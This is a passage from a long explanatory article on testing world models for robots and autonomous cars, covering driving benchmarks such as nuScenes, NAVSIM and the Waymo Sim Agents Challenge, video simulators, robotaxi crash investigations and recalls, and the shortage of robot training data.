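A policy that always failed would therefore appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while the prediction for a policy that always succeeded would be almost exact. The extra successes came mostly from grasps that failed on the real robot but succeeded in the model's prediction. After further training to make the model follow its commands more closely, the line nearly matched the ideal one, and the average error in the success rates fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

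Adding failures to the training data doesn't guarantee better predictions, because a model can start to predict worse outcomes for all actions. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), researchers trained world models that also estimate an action's value, which should be high for actions that succeed. Adding new policy failures reduced overoptimism by 12.4 percentage points, but it lowered the estimated values of both successful and failing actions.

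Lower optimism can be misleading. In one comparison, the researchers replayed altered versions of recorded actions and deliberately labeled every replay a failure, although 580 had succeeded. Optimism fell, but the model separated good and bad actions by only 0.103 on average, compared with 0.282 under the researchers' own method, which checks what each altered action really leads to. For testing policies, this separation is more informative than optimism alone.

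### Planning with a world model

Planning requires a more accurate world model than ranking policies does. A planner compares several possible actions in one scene, so the model's errors don't average out as they can when policies are ranked over hundreds of runs. The planner may even pick a badly aimed grasp because the model overestimates how well it will work.

Robots can still plan with a learned predictive model. One planner uses a version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input. Given an image of the goal, it searches for movements that the model predicts will bring the scene's latent vector close to the goal's. After each movement, it plans again from the real scene, which limits how much errors grow. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way, although the training data included no recordings from either laboratory. The ContactWorld experiments with touch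 also used a planner.

Better predictions don't always make a robot more successful. In *World Models Dream of Success*, correcting the model's bias toward predicting success made control somewhat worse on RoboCasa's simulated household tasks. Using the corrected model to choose the best of several candidate actions had no statistically established benefit. The real-robot tests covered only one robot and two objects, so they don't show whether the method would help robots choose better grasps in general.

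## Driving experiments: recorded logs, simulated traffic and generated video

Researchers in a robotics lab can put the fruit back in its basket and try a different grasp, but they can't bring the same drivers back to a junction, with the same intentions, to see how they would have reacted if the car had braked earlier. They therefore test driving models on recordings, in simulated traffic or in generated video, each of which can give misleading results.

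### One recorded future

A driver waiting in a side road may pull out, stay put or creep forward for a better view. A recorded log contains only one of the possible futures for each sequence of past events, according to the web page for *Sim Agents*, a public competition run by the robotaxi company Waymo.

A driving log records only one outcome of each situation. Text has the same limitation, but a model trained with log-loss can learn from many similar passages. Driving logs also contain many similar situations, but other road users react to the car. If a log shows the car slowing and a waiting driver then pulling out, it doesn't show whether that driver would have waited if the car had kept its speed.

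More logs don't fully solve this. People often slow down because they have noticed that another driver is about to pull out. Some of those drivers would have pulled out anyway, so a model that learns from how often the two events occur together will overestimate how much slowing down causes others to pull out. Chatbots have a similar problem, because a recorded conversation doesn't show how the person would have answered a different reply.

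The simplest simulation replays a log and lets new software drive the car. In Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), the Baidu engineer Wang Liang describes a car that changes lanes a second earlier after a software update. Real drivers would adjust, but the replayed cars keep to their old paths. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) warns that replayed road users seem far more aggressive than real ones because they never give way. But simulated drivers that follow hand-written rules give way too readily.

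### A planner without cameras

For several years, researchers mostly compared camera-based planners on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. In this open-loop test, a planner proposed a path for the next three seconds, and its error was the average distance between that path and the one the human driver had taken.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a small network that received no camera or laser data. Its input was 21 numbers: the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. They compared it with VAD-Base, a strong planner that used the same kinds of information plus camera images.

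| Planner | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-Base | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| Small network, past positions and headings only | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| With acceleration added | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| With velocity also added | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| With the turn command also added | 0.29 m | 0.19% |

The turn command revealed part of the answer because it was derived from the car's recorded future movement. It was "left" if the car moved more than two meters to the left within the next three seconds. Even without the command, the small network's error was slightly lower than that of VAD-Base.

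Most driving in nuScenes is nearly straight. About 70% of the headings in the training data lie within 0.2 radians (11 degrees) of straight ahead, so continuing the car's present motion is usually close to correct. The collision rate didn't separate the planners well, because the difference between 0.19% and 0.14% came from two or three cases out of 4,819. The collision check also used a grid of half-meter squares, so coarse that it falsely reported collisions on about 2% of the paths that people had driven without hitting anything.

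Zhai and colleagues call their own network an impractical toy and blame the test. Schäfer and colleagues go further and argue that the camera-based planners weren't doing much more than extrapolating motion. The scores alone don't show this, because two planners can have the same average error for different reasons, especially when easy stretches of road make up most of the average. A follow-up study, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), confirmed that the car's own motion dominates results on this test and described relying on it as a shortcut that the unbalanced data allow.

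### Braking because the brake light is on

A shortcut that scores well on a recording can be dangerous once the policy controls the car. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives a standard example. A policy is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake if the indicator is already on.

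Suppose the brake indicator is on in 10% of the frames, and in 95% of those the driver is still braking in the next frame. Braking then stops in 0.5% of all frames and, over a long drive, starts in another 0.5%. A policy that copies the indicator therefore agrees with the driver 99% of the time. In closed loop it never brakes, because the indicator is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

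*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving a policy more information can make it drive worse. In its example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the policy learns to brake when it sees the light. Hiding the light would help, but hiding the speedometer might not, since a driver needs to know the speed. The paper's remedy is to find out which inputs matter, either by letting the policy act or by asking the expert what to do. DAgger also relies on running the policy and asking the expert. A planner that only extrapolates its own motion has a related weakness, since it can continue a stop that has begun but has no evidence about when to begin one.

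### From distance to consequences

Newer tests score what a planned path would lead to. In NAVSIM, which uses real recordings, the score for a four-second path is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C)/12

NC is zero if the car causes a serious collision, and DAC is zero if it leaves the drivable area. The other terms measure the time left before a possible collision, progress along the route and comfort. A path that ends in such a collision scores zero even if it is close to the human driver's. However, the other road users follow the recording, so NAVSIM is still an open-loop test.

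Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in the simulator CARLA, with 220 short routes and 44 kinds of interaction. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offense, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but commits both offenses scores 35 out of 100.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used published results to check whether open-loop scores predict this closed-loop score. Across seven planners, distance error predicted it poorly. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-lowest closed-loop score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the figures it lists give −0.14, and neither is statistically significant. Across eight planners, NAVSIM scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score.

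NAVSIM is therefore probably a better guide, but this comparison covered only eight planners, and only some of them were also in the first one. Progress along the route predicted the closed-loop score better (0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45), partly because nearly all the planners already avoided collisions in more than 98% of cases. SafeDrive, the most cautious planner, ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they say they used a version of the driving score for this comparison that reports slow driving separately.

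Researchers still use distance error. *SimWAM*, published in August 2026, reports results on NAVSIM, on a Waymo benchmark of rare situations that uses both human ratings and distance, and on a large Nvidia collection that it scores by distance alone. Human raters can give credit for a good path that differs from the recorded one.

The result of a closed-loop test also depends on how the simulated road users behave. Montali and colleagues point out that road users in the CARLA simulator follow simple built-in rules, so a planner may do well by exploiting drivers who always yield. Waymo set up its competition to encourage researchers to replace these rules with models that learn driving behavior from data.

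### Scoring simulated traffic

Entrants in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge receive a map and one second of recorded traffic. Their models generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds, moving up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians ten times a second. The models represent these road users as boxes on the map rather than as images. The rules require one model to move the self-driving car at each step and a separate model to move everyone else, so that engineers could in principle replace the car's model with new driving software.

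The score depends on how probable the recorded future is according to the 32 simulated ones. It covers features such as speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions, leaving the road and, since 2025, running red lights. For each feature, a program makes a histogram of the simulated values and looks up the recorded value. If a car collides in 4 of the 32 futures but didn't collide in the recording, for example, the simulator gets about 28/32, or 0.875, for that car's collisions. For a feature that changes over time, such as speed, the score is

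exp((1/T) Σ log p(t))

where p(t) is the histogram's probability for the recorded value at time t, and T is the number of time steps. The final result, called realism, is a weighted average over features and scenes.

This method rewards variety. Montali and colleagues found that one model scored 11% higher when it generated 32 different futures than when it repeated its most likely future 32 times. But the method averages probabilities over scenes instead of their logarithms, so it isn't strictly proper, meaning that the true probabilities don't always get the best score. If real cars collided in 2% of scenes, a simulator that gave every scene a 2% chance of a collision would average 0.98² + 0.02², or 0.96, on this feature, while a simulator without any collisions would average 0.98. Several entrants removed collisions from their futures, and Montali and colleagues caution that real traffic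 includes close calls and distracted drivers.

Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, list recent results under the 2025 rules:

| Simulator | Realism | Motion | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | 0.493 | 0.814 | 0.919 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 0.492 | 0.815 | 0.918 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.494 | 0.811 | 0.920 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 0.489 | 0.812 | 0.921 |
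| CAT-K | 0.7846 | 0.493 | 0.811 | 0.918 |
| SMART | 0.7814 | 0.485 | 0.809 | 0.915 |

The top five scores are within 0.002 of each other, so their order means little. The order may also have changed, because the leaderboards remain open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*, though the company isn't holding a formal contest in 2026. A perfect score isn't possible. Under the 2023 rules, even copying the recorded future 32 times scored 0.722, because the scoring method doesn't require events to happen at exactly the recorded moment.

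SMART and CAT-K use the same method as language models, predicting each road user's next short movement as a token from a vocabulary of motions and adding it to the history. AutoWorld instead generates continuous movements by diffusion and gets almost the same score. So good results don't depend on having a vocabulary, at least when road users are represented as boxes on a map.

### What the realism score leaves out

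The competition leaves out anyone who enters the scene after the simulation starts, including a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, which is one of the hardest cases for a real car.

A model can also score higher on realism but drive worse. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755. Policies that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.725 but collided less and completed more of their tasks. The more realistic model may still be better for imitating traffic, because real drivers make mistakes.

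Another problem comes from how companies collect the logs. A car may brake for an obstacle that the recording car can't see. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, argue that simulators trained on such logs learn to stop for no visible reason. They trained a second network to recognize collisions, departures from the road and traffic violations in simulated futures, then used it to steer CAT-K away from them. The share of scenes with a collision fell from 15.7% to 10.8%, and the share with a traffic violation fell from 36.5% to 26.6%. (Their rules also found violations in 20.7% of the original recordings, so some of these may be false alarms.)

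The realism score also fell, from 0.765 to 0.719. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that the score is higher for behavior that resembles the incomplete logs. It may also have fallen because the simulated futures apparently became much more alike, which is a real loss in a simulator that should cover everything drivers might do. Before the change, the simulated paths were on average 3.9 m from the recorded ones, and the closest in each set of futures was 2.0 m away. Afterward, the average was 3.5 m, but the closest was 3.3 m away.

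AutoWorld deals with missing causes by adding lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A world model predicts which parts of the space around the car will be occupied, and a second model uses this prediction to move the simulated road users. In the scenes with the most hidden road users, 14.6% of AutoWorld's simulated road users collided, compared with 58.0% for a similar model that received only boxes and a map. Adding lidar directly to that model lowered its rate to 42.7%. The sensor data seem to help, but AutoWorld's sampling method also favors futures without collisions, so the world model may not account for the whole improvement.

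Entrants in the competition control both the self-driving car and the traffic, so the score doesn't measure how the traffic reacts to someone else's software. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested this separately by having independent planners drive the car. The rate of collisions between the car and the simulated traffic was 10% to 13% in AutoWorld and 35% to 38% in Nexus, an earlier simulator. A high collision rate might mean that the planner is bad or that the simulated drivers don't react as people would.

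### Video simulators and the evidence for them

A planner can be tested in a simulator that shows road users as boxes on a map, but software that drives directly from sensor data needs simulated sensor data. Several companies now generate this data with world models.

Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model in February. It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and produces camera and lidar data. In one demonstration, the simulation begins with a recording of a real encounter with a wrong-way driver, then switches to generated images as Waymo's software takes evasive action. A version that needs less compute generates longer scenes. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that additional training taught the model to produce lidar data, and that it can generate tornadoes, flooded streets and elephants on the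 road.

The British company Wayve makes a line of video-generating models called GAIA. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose inputs include the car's own motion, the arrangement of other road users, the environment and the road layout. It generates video for several cameras at once, in British, American and German settings. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025. According to EVMagz, it has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data. Wayve designed it to turn real scenes into dangerous "what-if" versions. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that Wayve presents it as a tool for evaluating driving software.

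Baidu presented a rival, Apollo World, in November 2026. Wang Liang says its purpose is to evaluate driving rather than produce videos, meaning that it should let a simulated car complete whole trips in traffic that responds to the car.

These demonstrations show that the models can generate varied and convincing scenes, but not that the other drivers react correctly or that the car follows its steering. The simulators would be most useful for rare events, but their fidelity is hardest to check there because few recordings exist for comparison. A paired test like the one in *WorldOracle* would be more informative than another demonstration.

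### Better pictures, worse steering

In July 2026, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues tested two openly available driving models in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*. Vista, from 2024, generates whole clips at once, while Epona, from 2025, generates one frame at a time. Each model produced 400 videos, 50 for each of eight maneuvers such as curving left or starting to move. A separate network then estimated the car's maneuver and path from each video.

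| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (FVD, lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Same, with more weight on motion (CD-FVD, lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Carried out the commanded maneuver | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Ended within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Time before average error exceeded 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

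Vista's video was closer to real footage, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. Both models matched more than the 12.5% of maneuvers expected from random guessing, so they did respond to commands, but both did badly at starting and stopping. Epona exceeded the 1.8 m limit, half the width of an American highway lane, within about three seconds.

With only two models, the comparison shows that good picture quality and accurate steering don't always go together, but not how often. The path estimates had an average error of 0.77 m on real video, which is small compared with the difference between the models but could be larger on generated footage. The researchers also took Vista's videos from an earlier benchmark but generated Epona's themselves. Most importantly for traffic, they measured only whether the model's own car followed its commands, so a model could score perfectly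 even if other drivers ignored the car.

Oefinger and colleagues propose a ladder of tests that a world model should pass before its results count as safety evidence:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stays coherent. |
| L1 | Different commands lead to suitably different videos. |
| L2 | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and a stated length of time, and the simulator detects and refuses anything outside them. |
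| L3 | Engineers can detect failures outside those limits and tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused them. |
| L4 | Within the limits, results in the simulator predict results on the road. |

L2 matters because a new policy may swerve or brake in ways that the human drivers in the training data rarely do. Vista and Epona passed L1, but the researchers measured only one part of L2, the length of time. They also say that the order of the levels is untested. A strong result at L4 would be persuasive even if the simulator's pictures were mediocre.

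Robot researchers have produced some evidence of the L4 kind by comparing robots' success rates in world models with their real success rates. This comparison is harder for cars because serious failures are rare. Baidu says each new version of its software must drive 700,000 km with a safety operator and no dangerous situations before it carries passengers. From that record, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that dangerous situations occur less than about once every 230,000 km. To check whether a simulator ranks versions correctly by safety, they would need real failure rates for several versions, including some too unsafe to put on the road.

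## Crash investigations and recalls of deployed vehicles

Driverless cars have driven enough on public roads to encounter some of the rare situations that are hard to check in a simulator. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a few crashes in depth. Companies that find a safety defect file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update. The company writes the report, including any explanation of the cause.

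Driving software traditionally works in three stages. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction forecasts how those objects will move, and planning chooses the car's path. No company or investigator attributed any of the failures below to a learned world model, and most of the reports don't describe how the software worked.

### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car was approaching at 45 mph (72 km/h) and detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It kept tracking her but never predicted her path correctly, and it didn't slow down for her.

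The car detected her from about 100 m away. A car going 45 mph can stop in 29 m by braking hard, at about 7 m/s², so the sensors had given enough warning.

The changes of class affected the prediction because the software used different assumptions about how each kind of object moves. The broadcaster KQED quotes the NTSB's preliminary finding that the classes came with "varying expectations of future travel path". A vehicle or a bicycle usually continues along its lane, while a person on foot may be crossing it. The software's design also made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Changing an object's class harms the prediction even more if a program then ignores the object's earlier positions, which are the best evidence of where it is going.

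The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator was streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If the car had begun braking hard half a second after it detected the danger, it would have been going about 26 mph at the point of impact.

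Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. After the crash, the company made it available again, added a second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The failure involved perception, prediction and planning. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

### A bus, a towed pickup and a hesitant driver

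On March 23, 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. When the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software still treated the hidden front section as moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report.

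This was a failure of prediction under partial observability. A belief state keeps an estimate of things that are out of view, but the estimate has to change when new evidence arrives. The rear section of the bus was visibly slowing, so the front section attached to it had to be slowing too. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release that January and issued a correction two days after the crash.

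In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backward along the center turn lane, with the pickup partly in the next lane. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, so it kept traveling at an angle instead of directly behind the truck. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

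Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the risk to incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion but doesn't give the predicted path. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line behind the tow truck, as a trailer normally would.

Waymo's cars shared the same software, so when one misjudged a situation, the next was likely to make the same mistake, as the repeated collision shows. With human drivers, the next may well judge a strange vehicle correctly even if the first did not. Sharing software also allowed Waymo to correct the whole fleet, which it did between December 20 and January 12.

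Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a different kind of prediction failure. On April 8, 2025, a car slowly pulled out of a driveway ahead of one of its empty robotaxis in Las Vegas. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right, according to Claims Journal (2025). The car instead stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass, and the robotaxi braked hard but hit it.

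Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) calls this an "inaccurately confident prediction". A driver who creeps forward may well pull out, so the forecast was reasonable as one possibility. The mistake was choosing a path that worked only if the forecast came true. Zoox found in simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. Two days after the crash, it resumed driverless operation in areas with lower maximum speeds, and by April 17 it had updated the software on all its vehicles.

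### Water, cones and police officers

Waymo's recalls in 2026 mostly concern how its cars interpret a scene rather than how they predict another vehicle's path. On April 20, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the floodwater, in San Antonio, swept the car away.

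The car detected the water, so its perception worked at least in part. The software may have underestimated the depth, failed to predict what the water would do to the car, or followed a rule that called only for slowing down. Waymo left the field for the cause blank. While it developed a permanent remedy, it first sought to keep cars from driving in places and at times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

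In April and May, Waymo cars also entered freeway construction zones 13 times. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in which cars didn't recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on one day. Waymo attributes these entries to the cars failing to recognize the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The Phoenix cases therefore look like perception failures, while those in the Bay Area may also have involved planning. None of the 13 events led to a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

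Waymo changed the software to recognize these zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by June 29, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo issued another update on November 6. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

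The next day, according to Rivers, a Waymo car used the shoulder to try to pass police vehicles forming a rolling roadblock. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo soon stopped freeway driving nationwide, which is also its interim remedy in the recall it filed on November 19. A separate recall filed the same day concerns cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand.

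Waymo has had a longer-running problem with school buses. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then moved on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had evidently responded to the bus, so they probably did not simply fail to detect it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software update had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had installed the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

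Another developer, Avride, recalled its vehicles in August 2026 because they could change lanes or merge without yielding. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* lists 16 earlier crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In some, Avride's vehicles moved into the path of other vehicles, and in others they hit stationary objects. A bad forecast could explain an unsafe lane change, but so could a planner that accepts gaps that are too small.

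The NTSB is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a student on foot. The student reported minor injuries. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the crash.

### How the failures divide

| Case | Vehicles covered | Stage that failed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian (2018) | One test car | Perception, prediction and planning | Backup braking and closer supervision |
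| Cruise, bus (2023) | 300 | Prediction | New software |
| Waymo, towed pickup (2023) | 444 | Prediction | New software |
| Zoox, creeping car (2025) | 270 | Prediction, with a plan that relied on it | New software |
| Waymo, flooded road (2026) | 3,791 | Unclear after detection | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Waymo, construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | Perception, planning or both | New software and operating changes |
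| Waymo, closed lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | Perception and possibly planning | No freeway driving |
| Waymo, police hand signals (November 2026) | 4,488 | Unclear | New software |
| Avride, lane changes (2026) | 223 | Unclear | New software |

The vehicle counts include every car that had the software, whether or not it made the mistake. Waymo's later recalls are larger mainly because its fleet has grown.

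Companies blamed prediction most clearly in the cases of the bus, the pickup and the creeping car. In each, the self-driving car had detected the other vehicle but misjudged what it would do next. The bus and the pickup were also moving in ways that ordinary driving data rarely contain. The other cases show that even a perfect forecast of everyone's motion wouldn't be enough for safe driving, because cars must also avoid stationary objects such as a row of cones.

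In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of autonomous vehicles, asks whether the repeated failures are a drawback of a switch to end-to-end learning, in which one network covers several stages. Koopman gives no evidence for this explanation, and the recall reports neither confirm nor rule it out.

### Crashes per mile

Recall reports describe failures without counting the trips that went well. Waymo's own figure, which Rivers cites, is that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A comparison of this kind has the form

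reduction = 1 − (fleet crashes / fleet miles) / (human crashes / human miles)

Suppose a fleet has one serious crash over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20. That is a 95% reduction, but with only one crash, chance has a large effect, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 99.9%. Deaths are even harder to compare. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without one before engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

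A fleet that stays off flooded roads and freeways should be compared with people driving on similar roads in similar weather, because a broader comparison can make it look safer than it is. Differences in reporting can make the fleet look worse, because robotaxi companies have to report crashes to NHTSA under a standing order, while human drivers often don't report minor ones. Serious crashes are less affected because they are harder to leave unreported.

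A crash rate also leaves out dangerous events that don't cause a crash. The 24 entries into closed lanes and construction zones that Waymo reported in 2026 caused no collisions, so they don't raise its crash rate. California's regulators still called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because construction workers were present in such zones. Koopman argues that the failed fixes cast doubt on how Waymo checks its updates. That doubt matters for crash rates too, because they are measured on the software that drove the miles, and each update changes that software.

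Even if the 95% figure is exactly right, the software may crash less because it never gets drunk or looks at a phone, rather than because it predicts traffic better than people do. Wilkins quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying that the company is reducing crashes that result from "human impairment, distraction, or error". The software could crash much less often than the average driver and still be worse than an attentive driver at predicting what a bus will do.

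### Safety without accurate long-range prediction

A car can also make up for weak predictions by replanning. Suppose it makes a new plan ten times a second and carries out only the first 0.1 seconds of each. With the velocity error of 0.28 m/s from the earlier example, a pedestrian's predicted position is off by 85 cm after three seconds but by only 3 cm when the next reading arrives, so the car can correct its estimate before most of the error builds up.

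Replanning only helps if the car still has a safe option when it discovers a mistake. The simplest option is to stop. At speed v, with a reaction time t and braking at a rate a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 3.3 m to stop from 20 km/h, 17 m from 50 km/h and 67 m from 105 km/h. If every plan lets the car stop within the space that is sure to stay clear, stopping is always an option for the next plan.

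This replaces the difficult question of what other people will do with the easier one of what they could do. In the earlier calculation, seeing nobody beside the parked van still left a 4% risk of a hidden pedestrian. A car 10 m from the spot where someone might step out can stop in time if it is going no faster than 38 km/h, so it doesn't have to know whether anyone is there. Similarly, a car that leaves enough room in case a bus brakes hard doesn't have to know whether it will.

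The margin also determines how far ahead predictions have to be reliable. Stopping takes about 2.2 seconds from 50 km/h and 4.4 seconds from 105 km/h. At the higher speed, forecast errors have twice as long to grow, and the car travels four times as far before it stops. The speed threshold in Zoox's recall fits this pattern, although the company didn't give a reason for it.

A car with margins wide enough for everything other drivers could do would never enter a busy junction, so engineers have to assume some limits on others' behavior, and these assumptions can be wrong. Braking can also cause a crash. According to Claims Journal's 2025 article, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox in 2024 after two rear-end collisions injured motorcyclists, and closed it after the company recalled its software over a braking problem.

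Replanning helps least against an error that persists from one plan to the next. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one can repeat the error in every plan. The Cruise car could likewise repeat its error as long as its software treated the front of the bus as moving.

Companies can avoid some of these errors by limiting where their cars drive. Zoox kept its driverless cars off faster roads until it had a fix, and Waymo has withdrawn from freeways. Such limits can make a fleet safer within days without improving its predictions, but they reduce the number of trips it can offer.

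## Comparisons of data and scaling

Many of the failures described so far could come from too few examples. Driving logs contain few pickups being towed backward, and robot demonstrations contain few missed grasps. If a shortage of data is the main reason predicting the physical world has been harder than predicting text, collecting more data should close the gap without new kinds of models or sensors.

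### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage of robot data comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025). By this estimate, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of video and motor commands, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the vision-language model's would take about 100,000 years.

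The training text for a large language model could plausibly take one person 100,000 years to read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, day and night, reads 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years.

The amount of robot data available depends on which kinds are counted. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. More recently, the robotics company Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of physical interaction, according to *Would “The Great Parallel” for Embodied AI Come True?*, an investor's essay. People recorded those hours with cheap wearable devices instead of controlling robots. The essay also lists LingBot-VLA, one of the largest openly released models trained on data from remotely controlled robots.

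| Data | Length in years | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large model | 100,000 | – |
| Video on YouTube | 35,000 | 3 to 1 |
| Generalist AI, wearable devices | 57 | 1,750 to 1 |
| Ambi Robotics, package sorting | 22 | 4,500 to 1 |
| LingBot-VLA, remotely controlled robots | 2.3 | 44,000 to 1 |

The 100,000-year estimate also assumes that data collection never speeds up. If the stock of robot data started at one year and doubled annually, it would pass 100,000 years after 17 years. Goldberg accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and doubts only that the public and investors will wait that long.

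### Hours of text and hours of motion

An hour of robot motion can contain much less new information than an hour of reading, but the estimate treats them as equal. An hour of reading covers 15,000 words, each chosen by a writer. A robot that folds the same towel for an hour, recording ten observations a second, collects 36,000, most of them nearly identical to the one before. Measured by new information, the gap is therefore larger than it looks. Better recording can narrow it. One training episode for DreamZero, an Nvidia policy built on a video model, is a continuous five-minute sequence with about 42 different subtasks, while older methods need about 50 repeats of picking up a cup.

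A robot also doesn't have to learn everything from robot data. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Engineers usually make one by training a vision-language model further on robot recordings, so it already has some information from the web about objects such as peaches and crates. It needs the recordings only to learn how to move, but nobody knows how many years of recordings that takes.

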